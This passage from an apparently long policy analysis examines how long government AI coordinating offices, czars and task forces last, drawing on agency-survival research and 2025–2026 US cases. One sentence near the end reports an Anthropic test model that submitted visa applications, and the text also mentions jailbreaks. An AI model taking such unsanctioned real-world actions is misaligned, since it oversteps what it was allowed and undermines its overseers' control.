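All of these studies draw on the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of federal bodies. The *Administrative Agency Insulation Data Set Code Book* (2011) sets out the rules for Lewis's data. Those rules determine how far the results apply to coordinating offices. Lewis began with 776 bodies created between 1946 and 1996 and kept 438. The table applies his rules to the five kinds of unit that governments have used for AI.

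| Kind of unit | In Lewis's data? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Czar | No | An adviser with no organisation has no agency to list |
| Central office in the White House | Yes, if the manual lists it | Lewis gave Executive Office units their own category |
| Council | Some | Lewis dropped bodies whose only function was advice |
| Chief officer role | No | Lewis dropped support offices common to every cabinet department |
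| Technical body | Doubtful | Lewis dropped research institutions and bodies too small for the manual |

White House units are partly covered. One of the bodies that ended was the Council on Economic Policy, which was founded in 1973 and absorbed by another White House board a year later, according to The Wilson Quarterly. Chief officer roles are not covered, and a testing centre such as CAISI, a small unit within a measurement agency, probably would not have qualified.

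The units missing from Lewis's data are probably more fragile than those in it. Kuipers and colleagues examined one group in the data, the independent administrations and their component offices, and found that 43 of the 51 components (84 percent) had ended, compared with ten of the other 25 (40 percent). The finding about small budgets also supports this. Lewis's rate of 3.8 percent a year is therefore better treated as a minimum for a small AI office than as a forecast.

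Evidence on units close to the president is thinner but consistent with this. The Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Office of the President* describes some of its components as lasting and others as "brief experiments", and attributes durability largely to usefulness to the president. The New Deal list also includes five bodies that were coordinators, judging by their names and duties. The National Emergency Council and the Central Statistical Board lasted six years each, the National Power Policy Committee five, the National Planning Board ten, and the Committee for Reciprocity Information, which dealt with trade agreements, 29. Four of the five ended within ten years, compared with only about half of all the New Deal bodies, but a hand-picked sample this small cannot establish a rate.

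Chief officer roles may follow a different pattern. To end one, a government has to withdraw the requirement for it from every agency, and the post can stand empty for years without that happening. None of these studies measured how often governments take that step, and they count only formal endings. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledged that budget cuts can effectively end an agency, but excluded such cases as rare and often a prelude to formal closure. That may be true of large agencies with their own budget lines, but the White House pandemic office, which lost all its staff while its statute remained in force, suggests that it is not true of small ones.

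The AI units are too few and too young to give a reliable rate of their own. By December 2026, the nine main American, British and European units had existed for a combined total of about 28 years. At Lewis's average rate, one of them should have ended in that time. One did, the UK's Office for AI, or two if Sacks's departure counts as the end of the czar's role. A rate of 8 percent a year would have produced about two endings, so the record fits either rate. CAISI, the American chief AI officers and the UK's AI Security Institute all date from 2023, and have just entered the period, from three to eight years old, when the 142 independent agencies were most at risk.

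The American pattern may not hold for the British and European units. Lewis's explanation of why insulated agencies last assumes that Congress can disagree with the president. A British government normally has a majority in Parliament, which leaves much less room for disagreement. It can also pass new laws more easily, and Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell, whom Lewis cites, argued that formal protections count for less in two-party parliamentary systems. European agencies may also end differently. Mergers and absorptions were rare among the 142 American agencies, but studies of Irish and Dutch agencies cited by Kuipers and colleagues found them common. The UK's Office for AI, for example, was absorbed into the science department.

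## Whether a statute protects an office

Only one of the main AI units, the US National AI Initiative Office, began with a statute. Supporters of other units often want to write them into law so that a new leader cannot close them with a signature. Members of Congress have introduced bills to do this for CAISI. A statute makes an office harder to close but does much less to keep it staffed and consulted.

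### How hard each legal basis is to undo

| Legal basis | Who can undo it | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement or appointment | The president | Nothing in writing | AI czar |
| Secretary's or minister's decision | That official or a successor | A new decision | CAISI |
| OMB memorandum | The budget director | A new memorandum | Chief AI officers |
| Executive order | The president | A new order | National Economic Council |
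| Statute | Congress and the president | A repeal, or an end to funding | Office of the National Cyber Director |

The legal bases for an office that need no vote in Congress, such as executive orders and OMB memoranda, differ mainly in who can undo them. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 set over 100 requirements for agencies, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. OMB replaced its March 2024 memorandum on agencies' use of AI after thirteen months. The chief AI officers survived because the new memorandum kept them, but OMB could have left them out.

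A statute makes an agency much harder to end. Lewis noted in 2004 that if a president created an agency, its opponents need to persuade only the president. If Congress created it, they also need to persuade the committees that write its law, the committees that fund it, and majorities in both chambers.

From 1945 to 1984, presidents regularly had authority to submit reorganisation plans, which usually took effect unless Congress stopped them in time. That authority lapsed after the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983, so a statutory agency is harder for a president to close now than many of those in Lewis's data were.

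Congress can also end an office without repealing the statute that created it. It closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by cutting off its funding, and the office's founding act is still law.

### How much longer statutory agencies last

Lewis recorded five features that limit a president's control over an agency: creation by statute, exclusion from reorganisation plans, exemption from OMB's normal budget review, fixed terms for leaders, and rules that balance the parties on a board. Of his 423 agencies, 42 percent had a statute. His main model treats the logarithm of an agency's lifetime as a sum:

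ln *T* = 2.26 + 0.49*s* + (other features) + 1.39*z*

Here *T* is the lifetime in years, *s* is 1 for an agency with a statute and 0 for one without, and *z* is a random draw from a normal distribution that represents luck and everything Lewis did not measure. A statute adds 0.49 to the logarithm of *T*, which multiplies the expected lifetime by *e*^0.49, or about 1.6. An agency with none of the other features in the model has a median life of about 9.6 years without a statute and 15.6 years with one.

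The table converts his published coefficients in the same way. The last column comes from a separate Cox model, which also accounts for events during an agency's life, such as wars and changes of party.

| Feature | Expected lifetime multiplied by | Yearly hazard multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 1.6 | 0.54 |
| Excluded from reorganisation plans | 11.6 | 0.10 |
| Exempt from normal OMB review | 4.1 | 0.30 |
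| Fixed terms for leaders | 1.5 | 0.63 |
| Party balance on the board | 3.2 | 0.46 |

The factor of 11.6 is uncertain because only one agency excluded from reorganisation plans ever ended, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. The estimate for party balance is also uncertain because only 23 agencies had it. The estimate for fixed terms is weak because its standard error is three-quarters of its size. The estimate for statutes is more reliable because the data contain many agencies of each kind.

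Lewis also wrote that a statute raises the chance of lasting fifteen years by 10 to 15 percentage points, and of lasting fifty years by 20 to 30. His main model is consistent with the fifteen-year figure but not the fifty-year one. With a coefficient of 0.49 and a spread of 1.39, the survival gap between those with and without a statute cannot exceed about 14 points at any age, so the fifteen-year figure is safer to use.

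*Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), an earlier study by William Howell and Lewis, found that agencies presidents create on their own are less insulated from presidential control than those Congress creates, and that presidents create more of them when Congress finds it hard to legislate. A president who founds an office alone has good reason to keep control of it, which leaves the next president with the same control. Five of the six main American AI units began this way.

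Insulation can also make coordination harder, because statutes that protect agencies from a president also protect them from anyone the president sends to coordinate them. In the late 1930s Senator Harry Truman argued that an independent commission should regulate the nation's waterways, to keep transport out of politics. As president a few years later, he complained that transport policy was split among bodies he could not direct, and came to favour a single department.

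### The cyber director

In 2018, while John Bolton was reorganising the National Security Council's staff, the White House abolished its cybersecurity coordinator, a post that no statute had established. Congress responded by creating the Office of the National Cyber Director in the defence act that became law on 1 January 2021. The same act created the National AI Initiative Office. The cyber director advises the president, coordinates cyber strategy across the government, and needs Senate confirmation.

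The office survived the change of party in 2025. Trump nominated his own director, Sean Cairncross, who had served since August 2025, according to CBS News' *White House national cyber director leaving his post, official says* (2026). The office weakened in 2026. Its head of policy, Thomas Lind, and a deputy policy official left around June. Nextgov/FCW's *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency* reported that morale had fallen steeply, which unnamed sources attributed partly to doubts in government and industry about the office's handling of AI and cybersecurity. Lind's replacement came on loan from CISA, the cyber defence agency, which was also short of staff.

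Cairncross's departure became public on 19 November. Accounts of the reason differ, though both could be true. Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cited two sources who said that he did not want to serve another two years and was leaving in time for the Senate to confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, wrote that Stephen Miller, Trump's chief of staff, had reportedly pushed for the exit, arguing that Cairncross lacked the credentials. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting director.

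The office has done some substantive work. It had a leader throughout, drafted the administration's seven-page cyber strategy, and contributed to the executive order on AI. Cairncross also held technical meetings with Anthropic's leaders over the summer, after export controls had forced the company to withdraw models. But for eight months Susie Wiles, Miller's predecessor as chief of staff, brought the departments together on AI rather than the office, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. She could do this without a statute because everyone knew that she spoke for the president.

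### The National Economic Council

President Clinton created the National Economic Council by executive order in January 1993 to coordinate economic policy among the Treasury, the Commerce Department and other agencies. Any later president could have abolished it with another order, but it has lasted through all five changes of party in the White House since then.

Clinton also created the National Science and Technology Council by executive order in 1993, and GAO still listed it in 2025 among the bodies with a role in federal AI. But the Council on Economic Policy of the 1970s, which had a similar purpose to the National Economic Council and also lacked a statute, was short-lived. If agencies ended at the average rate Lewis found, roughly a quarter would still last nearly 34 years, so one or two old councils do not show that offices created by executive order are secure.

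The most likely reason the economic council has lasted is that each new president needs someone to settle arguments between economic departments, and can appoint a new director and change the agenda without amending the order that created the council. The council costs little, and an incoming president gains nothing by closing it. The same council has worked for presidents with opposite economic policies, so its survival has not helped preserve any one of those policies.

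### The National AI Initiative Office

The AI office has a stronger legal basis than the economic council but far less visible activity. The White House science office set it up days before Trump's first term ended, according to ITPro's *White House launches AI Initiative Office*. It has since formally survived two changes of the party in power.

The AI office's section of the U.S. Code directs the head of the science office to "establish or designate" the AI office and to appoint its director. Designating an office means giving the title to an existing unit, so the law does not require a new one. The section also requires "sufficient staff", including people on loan from departments, but sets no number. The Senate does not confirm the director.

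The office's current director and staff count are hard to find in public sources. GAO counted the office among ten oversight and advisory groups in September 2025, but it based its descriptions largely on laws, orders, charters and websites, so the listing is better evidence that the office has a legal duty than that it has a working team. Officials at the science office declined to meet the auditors but sent written comments. The office may still be working quietly on research policy, which was always most of its remit.

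A law can require a president to have an AI office, but he can still take advice from somewhere else. When AI became urgent, the White House did not turn to the office required by law. In October 2026, Trump gave the subject to the Super Intelligence Force instead.

### The argument for codifying an AI office

The case for putting an AI office into law has three premises:

1. Offices with a statute last longer than offices without one.
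2. The statute is the reason they last longer.
3. An office that lasts keeps doing its job.

If all three are true, a government that wants the job done for many years should give the office a statute.

Lewis's data are good evidence that statutory offices last longer among the agencies he studied. The data don't cover most kinds of AI unit, so the figure of 1.6 may not apply to a small White House office or a testing centre inside a larger agency. Still, nothing in the research suggests that a statute shortens an office's life.

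Congress tends to legislate for offices that many of its members already like, and these might have lasted without a statute. Suppose 50 offices have wide support and 50 have little, and that 70 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second last twenty years, whether or not they have a statute. If Congress gives statutes to 40 of the widely supported offices and 10 of the others, 31 of the 50 statutory offices will last twenty years, compared with 19 of the 50 without statutes. The survival rate would be 24 percentage points higher for the statutory offices even though the statutes had no effect.

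To address this objection, Lewis controlled for the type of work an agency did, because regulators last longer than other agencies whatever their design, and for whether one party held both the White House and Congress when the agency began. He also tried versions with the size of the majority, the seats that had recently changed hands, and the year of founding. The effect of a statute held up in all of them. But he had no measure of an agency's support among the people it served, which he said would have been the ideal measure, so his controls reduce the selection problem without removing it.

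Lewis's explanation, that insulated agencies last because they stay close to what Congress wants, also fits a coordinating office poorly. His evidence is that agencies with fixed terms or party balance last longer, although neither feature makes an agency much harder to close. A White House coordinator depends instead on the president, because departments cooperate with someone they believe has the president's support. Codifying such an office would mean a law had to be repealed to close it, but would not give it the independence that Lewis thought mattered more for durability.

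The two cyber posts come closest to a direct comparison. Trump's first administration abolished the one without a statute, and his second kept the one with a statute. But cybersecurity had become more important in the meantime, and one pair of cases isn't enough to tell how much each factor mattered. The statute probably helped, since Congress would have had to act to close the second office.

The weakest premise is that an office that lasts keeps doing its job. Lewis measured how long an agency's structure lasted, not whether its work continued. The work often continues in another body after an office ends. An office can also stop working while its statute stays in force, as the White House pandemic office did when it lost all its staff.

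### What defenders of codification reply

Supporters of a statute can accept most of this and argue that a law does more than prevent abolition.

One argument for putting an office in statute is that it can then have its own budget line, so a president who wants to cut its funding has to ask Congress openly. But Lewis found that having a separate budget line, as 62 percent of his agencies did, had no measurable effect on survival. The size of the first budget also had no measurable effect among the 245 agencies for which he had figures. The study of 142 independent agencies, however, found that those with the smallest budgets had a much higher risk of being ended. The two findings on budget size are hard to reconcile, and neither shows that a separate line protects an office as small as a White House staff of twenty.

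A stronger reply is that the Senate can question nominees at hearings, a test that a president who can appoint alone avoids. On 19 November Michael LoSapio, Trump's choice to run CISA, refused to tell senators who had won the 2020 election. Two senators, one from each party, have since said that they would place holds on his nomination, which would keep it out of any package of nominees that the Senate approves together. The holds may also leave CISA under an acting official for longer, and the same could now happen to the cyber director's post. By Isenstadt and Curi's account, Cairncross's early departure was meant to give the Senate time, which suggests that the White House expected this problem.

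A president who lets a council created by executive order fade away breaks no law. If he empties an office that a statute created, members of Congress can accuse him of ignoring their instructions, though it is harder for them to make him comply. "Sufficient staff" is too vague to enforce easily, and the science office could refuse to meet auditors from GAO, which works for Congress. GAO's review also covered groups with no statute, so that kind of scrutiny did not require a law.

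The last reply is that a permanent office can offer people a career, while a task force with a deadline has to borrow them. In practice, the statutory offices borrow staff too. When the cyber office took its new policy head from CISA, at least three other CISA officials had to change jobs. Borrowing is quick, but it disrupts the lending agency, which can usually ask for its people back.

Together, the replies support codification for a narrower purpose. A statute makes an office harder to abolish, forces some arguments into public, and keeps an emptied office in law so that a later president can revive it without new legislation. That last benefit matters most if building a new office would take years, as it might for one that needs classified facilities or a Senate-confirmed head. It matters less for a six-person policy staff that any president could rebuild within weeks.

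### Removal protection after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of a century, Congress could also limit the president's power to fire an agency's leaders. The Supreme Court largely removed that option in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026.

The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, whose five commissioners serve seven-year terms. The law let a president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his priorities. Slaughter sued. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises it on his behalf. The commission writes binding rules, enforces them in its own proceedings and sues companies, and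 the majority classed all of this as executive power. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the Constitution is silent on removal and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. She predicted chaos in the lower courts over which officials the ruling covers.

The president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar bodies at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The bodies themselves remain. When the Court has found a removal limit unconstitutional in recent decades, it has struck out the limit and left the rest of the statute in force. Fixed terms can also remain in the statute, but they now only limit how long a commissioner can serve without reappointment and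 no longer prevent the president from firing one early. Party-balance rules were not at issue, though a president can avoid much of their effect by firing the other party's members and leaving their seats empty.

The Court left officials appointed by department heads and judges of specialist courts such as the Tax Court for later cases, and it may have left civil servants too. Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger pointed out in the ABA Journal that the majority made no exception for civil service protections, although other precedents still support them. The Federal Reserve's governors kept their protection in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the protection because of the Reserve's distinct history, while the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes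 it as a narrow ruling that the administration had not given the governor it fired a chance to argue her case.

How much insulation this removes depends on how much there was. Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast, whom Lewis cites, found that presidents gained control of the National Labor Relations Board through ordinary appointments in about two years on average. In Lewis's own model, fixed terms and party balance matter more. A board by itself halves an agency's expected life, but an agency whose board has both fixed terms and party balance is expected to last about two and a half times as long as an agency with none of the three. If protected boards come to behave like ordinary ones, they may lose much of that advantage. The effect on closures could still be small, because a president has less reason to abolish a body he can now control.

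The ruling has little effect on existing AI coordinating offices, since czars and White House directors never had this protection. It matters more for agencies Congress might create. If an AI regulator could write rules for companies or take them to court, its leaders would have to answer to the president.

A body that only tests models and reports what it finds might be treated differently. The majority noted that not every office Congress creates holds executive power, and cited an earlier case that treated powers "of an investigative and informative nature" as possible aids to legislation. On that reasoning, Congress might be able to protect the head of a testing body that worked for Congress, as the Office of Technology Assessment did. No court has decided this, and the argument would be harder to make for CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department.

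The Congressional Research Service lists the tools Congress still has for bodies inside the executive branch. Congress can require Senate confirmation, set a quorum, require more than a simple majority for decisions, or prescribe procedures that an agency must follow before it acts. It can also take powers back, although Justice Neil Gorsuch warned that this might need enough votes to override a veto. Most of these tools work by preventing action. They would help keep a president from using an AI regulator against his opponents, but would do little if he wanted it to stop checking AI systems, because he could leave enough seats empty to deny it a quorum.

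## Czars and the backing of a leader

A czar has no programme and few staff of his own, so he depends on other officials. They cooperate because they expect the president or prime minister to take his side, and they stop when they no longer expect it. The statistical studies of agency survival leave czars out, so the evidence about them comes mostly from individual cases.

### How borrowed influence works

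Suppose a president asks a czar to arrange for the defence department to share its data on power grid attacks with the energy department. The defence secretary does not want to share the data, and the czar cannot order him to. The czar can call a meeting and suggest a compromise. If that fails, he can take the dispute to the president, so the secretary has to guess how the president would rule.

In an invented example, the secretary loses 10 units by sharing the data and 30 by refusing and then losing the argument in front of the president, because he has to share anyway and his standing suffers. He does better to give way whenever he thinks his chance of losing is above one in three. At 60 percent he shares the data, and the president never hears of the matter. If newspapers then report that the president is tired of the czar, the secretary may lower his estimate to 20 percent and refuse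 the next request. A czar can therefore lose influence in a week even if his title, staff and legal position stay the same.

A czar also has to limit how often he appeals to the president, who will see little point in having a czar if he must still settle three disputes a week himself. A small staff makes it hard to challenge what departments claim. If the Pentagon insists that sharing data would take two years, six people on loan from other agencies will struggle to prove otherwise.

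Presidents also appoint czars because the announcement shows the public that someone is in charge. An appointment can do this even if the czar never wins an argument with a department.

### The constitutional objection

Political scientists have reached different verdicts on czars. Justin Vaughn and José Villalobos (2015), in *Czars in the White House*, argue that presidents use them as a management tool because the federal government is too complex to steer through ordinary channels and partisan polarisation makes those channels slow. Mitchel Sollenberger and Mark Rozell (2012), in *The President's Czars*, argue that the practice undermines Congress and violates the Constitution.

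Sollenberger and Rozell define a czar as an executive official whom the Senate has not confirmed and who has the final say over budgets, a policy area or binding rules. Their objection starts from the Appointments Clause, under which the president needs the Senate's consent to appoint "Officers of the United States", although Congress may let the president or a department head appoint lesser officers alone. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law is an officer. If a czar has such authority without Senate confirmation or a statute authorizing the appointment, the appointment is unconstitutional.

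Defenders reply that most czars are ordinary presidential aides with no legal authority. They advise, and a Senate-confirmed secretary signs the rule or spends the money. The secretary can refuse, at the risk of dismissal, and Congress can question the secretary about the decision.

The disagreement is about whether practical power counts. If everyone in a department believes that a czar speaks for the president, the secretary's signature may be a formality, and Congress will question a person who did not make the decision. The defenders have the stronger legal argument, because the Court's test refers to authority under the laws. Sollenberger and Rozell's point about accountability is stronger, and it does not depend on the Appointments Clause.

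President George W. Bush made Tom Ridge the White House homeland security adviser after the attacks of September 2001. In early 2002, senators from both parties asked Ridge to testify about the homeland security budget. He declined, on the grounds that he was a presidential adviser, and offered informal briefings instead. The dispute added to the pressure for a department whose head would need Senate confirmation. Congress created one later that year, and Ridge became its first secretary.

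In April 2011, Congress also passed a spending law that barred funds for four of President Obama's czar positions, including those for health reform and climate. Obama signed it but said he would not read the ban on funds as limiting his power to choose his advisers. Some of the posts were already empty, so the law achieved little.

The objection does not apply to every official whom journalists call a czar. The Senate confirms the director of the drug policy office, the best known czar, and he testifies regularly, so he isn't a czar by Sollenberger and Rozell's definition.

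### Drugs, the Year 2000 bug and Ebola

Three earlier czars make a useful comparison because their tasks and powers differed so much.

| | Drug czar | Year 2000 czar | Ebola coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| In post | Since 1989 | February 1998 to spring 2000 | October 2014 to February 2015 |
| Legal basis | Statute of 1988 | Executive order | President's appointment |
| Main power | Certifies departments' drug budgets | Chairs a council of agencies | None of his own |
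| Task | Reduce drug use and its harms | Repair computers before a known date | Contain one outbreak |
| Result | Most goals missed | Few serious failures | No further spread inside the US |

Congress created the Office of National Drug Control Policy in 1988 and gave its director a power that few czars have had. Each year the departments with drug programmes must submit their drug budgets to him, and he certifies whether the money is enough to carry out the national strategy. If he refuses, the department has to put the amounts he asks for into its request to OMB. But the director cannot bind OMB or the president, who decide what goes to Congress.

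Directors have seldom refused to certify a budget. The best-known case came in November 1997, when Barry McCaffrey, a retired general, rejected the Pentagon's request of $809 million and asked for $141 million more. The two sides settled on a smaller increase. By then McCaffrey had Clinton's support, which his predecessor had lacked. In 1993 Clinton cut the office's staff from 146 to 25, although its statute and its power to certify budgets stayed in force. He let McCaffrey rebuild the staff in 1996, when drugs had become an election issue.

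The office has lasted through six changes of party in the White House, but its results have been poor. In 2013 GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed the seven goals the office had set in 2010 and found progress on only one of the five that had data. It also found that 59 of the 76 federal programmes for preventing and treating drug abuse, spread over 15 agencies, overlapped with at least one other. In 2017 GAO reported that the government had not fully achieved any of the seven goals. In 2019 it found that the office had issued no national strategy for 2017 or 2018, although the law required one. Annual overdose deaths rose from about 17,000 in 1999 to more than 100,000 in 2021.

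The overdose deaths are weak evidence against the office, because they depend far more on fentanyl supply and doctors' prescribing habits than on coordination in Washington. The overlapping programmes and missing strategies are better evidence, because preventing them was the office's job.

Many old computer systems stored years as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900. In February 1998, Clinton appointed John Koskinen to chair a council of agencies to address the problem, with a very small staff. The large departments had reported in May 1997 that about 21 percent of their critical systems were ready. By mid-December 1999 they reported 99.9 percent. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, although the Pentagon had trouble processing images from spy satellites.

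Koskinen had few powers of his own, but OMB collected progress reports from every department each quarter, Representative Stephen Horn published grades for each department, and Congress set aside $3.35 billion in emergency money. In a 2000 review, GAO credited this combination of leadership, money and outside scrutiny.

It is harder to tell whether the repairs were necessary. Italy and Russia spent much less and had few failures, which suggests that some of the American spending was wasted. But those countries may have relied less on old software and been able to use fixes that others had already developed. Either way, the comparison casts more doubt on the size of the threat than on the coordination, since the departments finished the work they had been told to do.

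Obama appointed Ron Klain, a lawyer who had been chief of staff to two vice presidents, on 17 October 2014, just after two nurses in Dallas had caught Ebola from a patient. Republicans criticised the choice because Klain had no background in medicine. His job was to get health, defence, homeland security and foreign aid officials to work to one plan. In early December the White House reported that 35 hospitals were ready to treat Ebola patients, up from three before the outbreak, and that 42 laboratories could test for it, up from 13 in August. Congress approved about $5.4 billion that month. By the time Klain left in February 2015, no one else had caught the disease inside the United States.

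Not all of that was his doing. The two nurses' infections came before he started, and hospitals were already changing their procedures. In Liberia, new cases were falling by the time he took the job, and the 11 treatment units the US military built there treated only 28 patients. Coordination explains the preparation of hospitals and laboratories better than it explains the rest of the record.

### Whether an end date is the reason

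Koskinen and Klain each had a fixed task and left when it was over, while the drug office has no defined point at which its work is finished and no end date. Having a short, fixed job probably helped them. A president's attention rarely stays on one problem for more than a year or two, so a czar with a short job can finish before it moves on. Departments may also concede more readily to someone who will soon be gone and cannot build a rival power base, and able people who would refuse a four-year post will leave private life for four months.

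But czars also look good when their problems end by themselves. The year 2000 was going to arrive whatever Koskinen did, and epidemics recede, but drug abuse has no such end point. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of an easier problem.

The efforts also differed in funding. Congress paid for the Year 2000 repairs and the Ebola response with new funds, so departments did not have to give up anything to cooperate. The drug czar asks them to move money from programs they prefer. Steven Rattner, the "car czar" of 2009, led the Treasury team that restructured General Motors and Chrysler and left after about five months. His task was also fixed, but the companies accepted his terms because they needed Treasury money to survive.

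Having a task that can be checked probably matters more than having an end date. Koskinen could list every critical system and mark whether each had been repaired, so a department could not hide that it had fallen behind. A deadline without such a list can still produce a document, as it did with Trump's AI action plan, but it provides no way to check whether departments then did what the document says.

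### From Sacks to Wiles

AI policy looks more like drug policy than like the Year 2000 bug, because the technology keeps changing and nobody can say when the work will be done. Yet everyone who has coordinated AI policy for Trump has held the job briefly or alongside another one.

Trump announced David Sacks's appointment in December 2024, before taking office. Sacks could serve only 130 days, which he spread over about fourteen months, up to March 2026. On average, he can have worked little more than two days a week on AI and cryptocurrency together. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported that he then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The new role kept him close to the White House, but nobody replaced him as czar for six months.

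During that time Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, did the coordinating. She had no title or office for the work, but The Information called her the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the White House. According to Pantazi, Caputo and Walker (2026), in *Trump replaces chief of staff Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller*, she was often the last person Trump consulted before a major decision. In terms of the earlier example, a secretary who defied her would have estimated his chance of losing at close to 100 percent.

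Her influence still had limits. She questioned the war in Iran and the administration's immigration tactics, but Trump went ahead with both. She was also doing the AI work while running the White House in an election year.

On 16 October Trump said there was "zero chance" that he would replace her. Republicans lost control of Congress on 3 November, he blamed her for the loss, and she resigned two days later. Stephen Miller took over on 9 November. Her resignation had nothing to do with AI, but she had been holding AI policy together. The Information reported that the White House was moving to fill the "void" that followed. A department whose dispute had been partly settled in October had to start again with Miller, whose views on AI and standing with Trump on the subject were less familiar.

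The arrangement also shows that the label of czar has little to do with accountability. A chief of staff needs no Senate confirmation and rarely testifies to Congress. Wiles had more influence over AI than Sacks could have had working two days a week, and Sollenberger and Rozell's objections apply to her at least as well as to him.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump said in September 2026 that he would create an "AI Force" and name a new czar, but gave few details. Later that month he told Axios reporters that he had somebody in mind for czar. When they suggested Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, he replied, "That's a good idea." Lotz and Curi (2026), in *Trump expected to tap DNI Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, also noted that Trump preferred light regulation and had called fears about AI's threat to humanity a hoax. Clayton took the security risks more seriously. At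 his July confirmation hearing, he had called AI an opportunity and a threat, and said that with such things "you better get your arms around it". He opposed a pause in development.

When Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, he gave it the task of coordinating the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, all of which are outside the government. The task did not include settling disputes between departments, which Wiles had been doing, although a body with this membership could do that too.

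The Super Intelligence Force's members include Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and Sacks (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). This is a strong list by the standards of interagency groups. Vance can reach the president without an appointment, and Andrew Ferguson, one of the Force's four leaders, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Ferguson has less protection than earlier chairs if he wants to act independently of the White House.

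The day after the launch, Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported that none of the officials named came from the Commerce Department, which runs the testing center CAISI, or from CISA, the cyber defence agency. Four weeks later, Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that CISA was still absent from public discussion of the Force, and that experts thought the Force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result. CISA officials may have been talking to the Force in private. Even so, the Force must either build its own relationships with operators, which took CISA years, or rely on those of CISA, which is short of staff.

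The Force has moved quickly on paper. Its 120 days began with the charter of 15 October, which puts the deadline at 12 February 2027. The risk report from the president's science advisers will cover three subjects:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses
- "model control and accountability"

If those advisers are the council that Sacks co-chairs, he will help write the report and then sit on the body that receives it.

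Stan reported that the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is to build a reporting system that should give the government early notice of breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks", in which users get around a model's safety restrictions. Another working group will follow up on the voluntary accord that AI company leaders signed in September, which provides for internal and external reviews of the companies' work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means that no court would enforce it.

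Within six weeks the Force had lost two of the people it depended on. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) noted that the Force was to report to Trump and Wiles, but Wiles left in early November. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who was to run the accord group with Clayton, left later that month.

Clayton has since taken on Cairncross's job as well. Kirsten Davies was initially going to act as cyber director, but the plan changed within days. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* that Trump would nominate Davies for the permanent post and that Clayton would act until the Senate confirmed her. In the meantime she advises him. Clayton now oversees the 18 agencies of the intelligence community, chairs the Force and runs the cyber office.

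This arrangement has some advantages. The three jobs overlap, as a senior official told Sabin (2026), in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*. One person can now settle disputes between the intelligence agencies and the cyber office. Because Clayton runs an established intelligence office, he also has staff and a budget that Sacks never had.

Holding three jobs leaves him less time for each. In late November his public appearances were mostly about another subject, a run of technology outages, which he discussed before a House committee on 18 November and on three television programmes the following Sunday. A former CISA official told Sabin that the changes could concentrate more authority in the White House. Another former official complained that constant turnover had left the country with "no cyber leadership team in place". Both may be right, since an official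 can gain authority over more subjects while having less time for each. Former officials have their own reasons to dislike the administration's choices, but the vacancies and the three jobs are matters of record.

Clayton's other posts partly address the constitutional objection. The Senate confirmed him as intelligence director on a party-line vote, and he testifies to Congress. That vote came two months before he became czar, so senators had no chance to vote on whether he should coordinate AI policy. But once Democrats take over the committees in January, they can call him to testify about intelligence and cyber policy and ask about AI as well. Sacks, as a White House adviser, could have declined to testify far more easily.

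The February deadline applies to the Force's report, and incidents at AI companies will continue after it. Koskinen's council could close in 2000 because the date it was preparing for had passed, but Michael's reporting system will need people to read incident reports and decide which deserve an inquiry for as long as companies send them. If the Force disbands after finishing its report, some department will have to take over that work. The Pentagon, where Michael already works, is an obvious candidate.

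## What lets a cross-cutting office change what departments do

A department can send someone to every meeting a coordinating office holds, return every form and still work much as it did before. Judging such an office therefore requires asking whether departments comply with its requests, whether they work differently as a result, and whether the public is better off.

### Three levels of effect

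Suppose a new office tells departments to test any AI system before using it to decide benefit claims. If the welfare department sends in a test report, it has complied. If officials hold back a faulty system because of the test, their practice has changed. If fewer people then lose money they are owed, results for the public have changed. But the department could comply without changing its practice, for example by running the test after signing the contract. It could also fix the fault and still turn away the same people because of a badly drafted rule.

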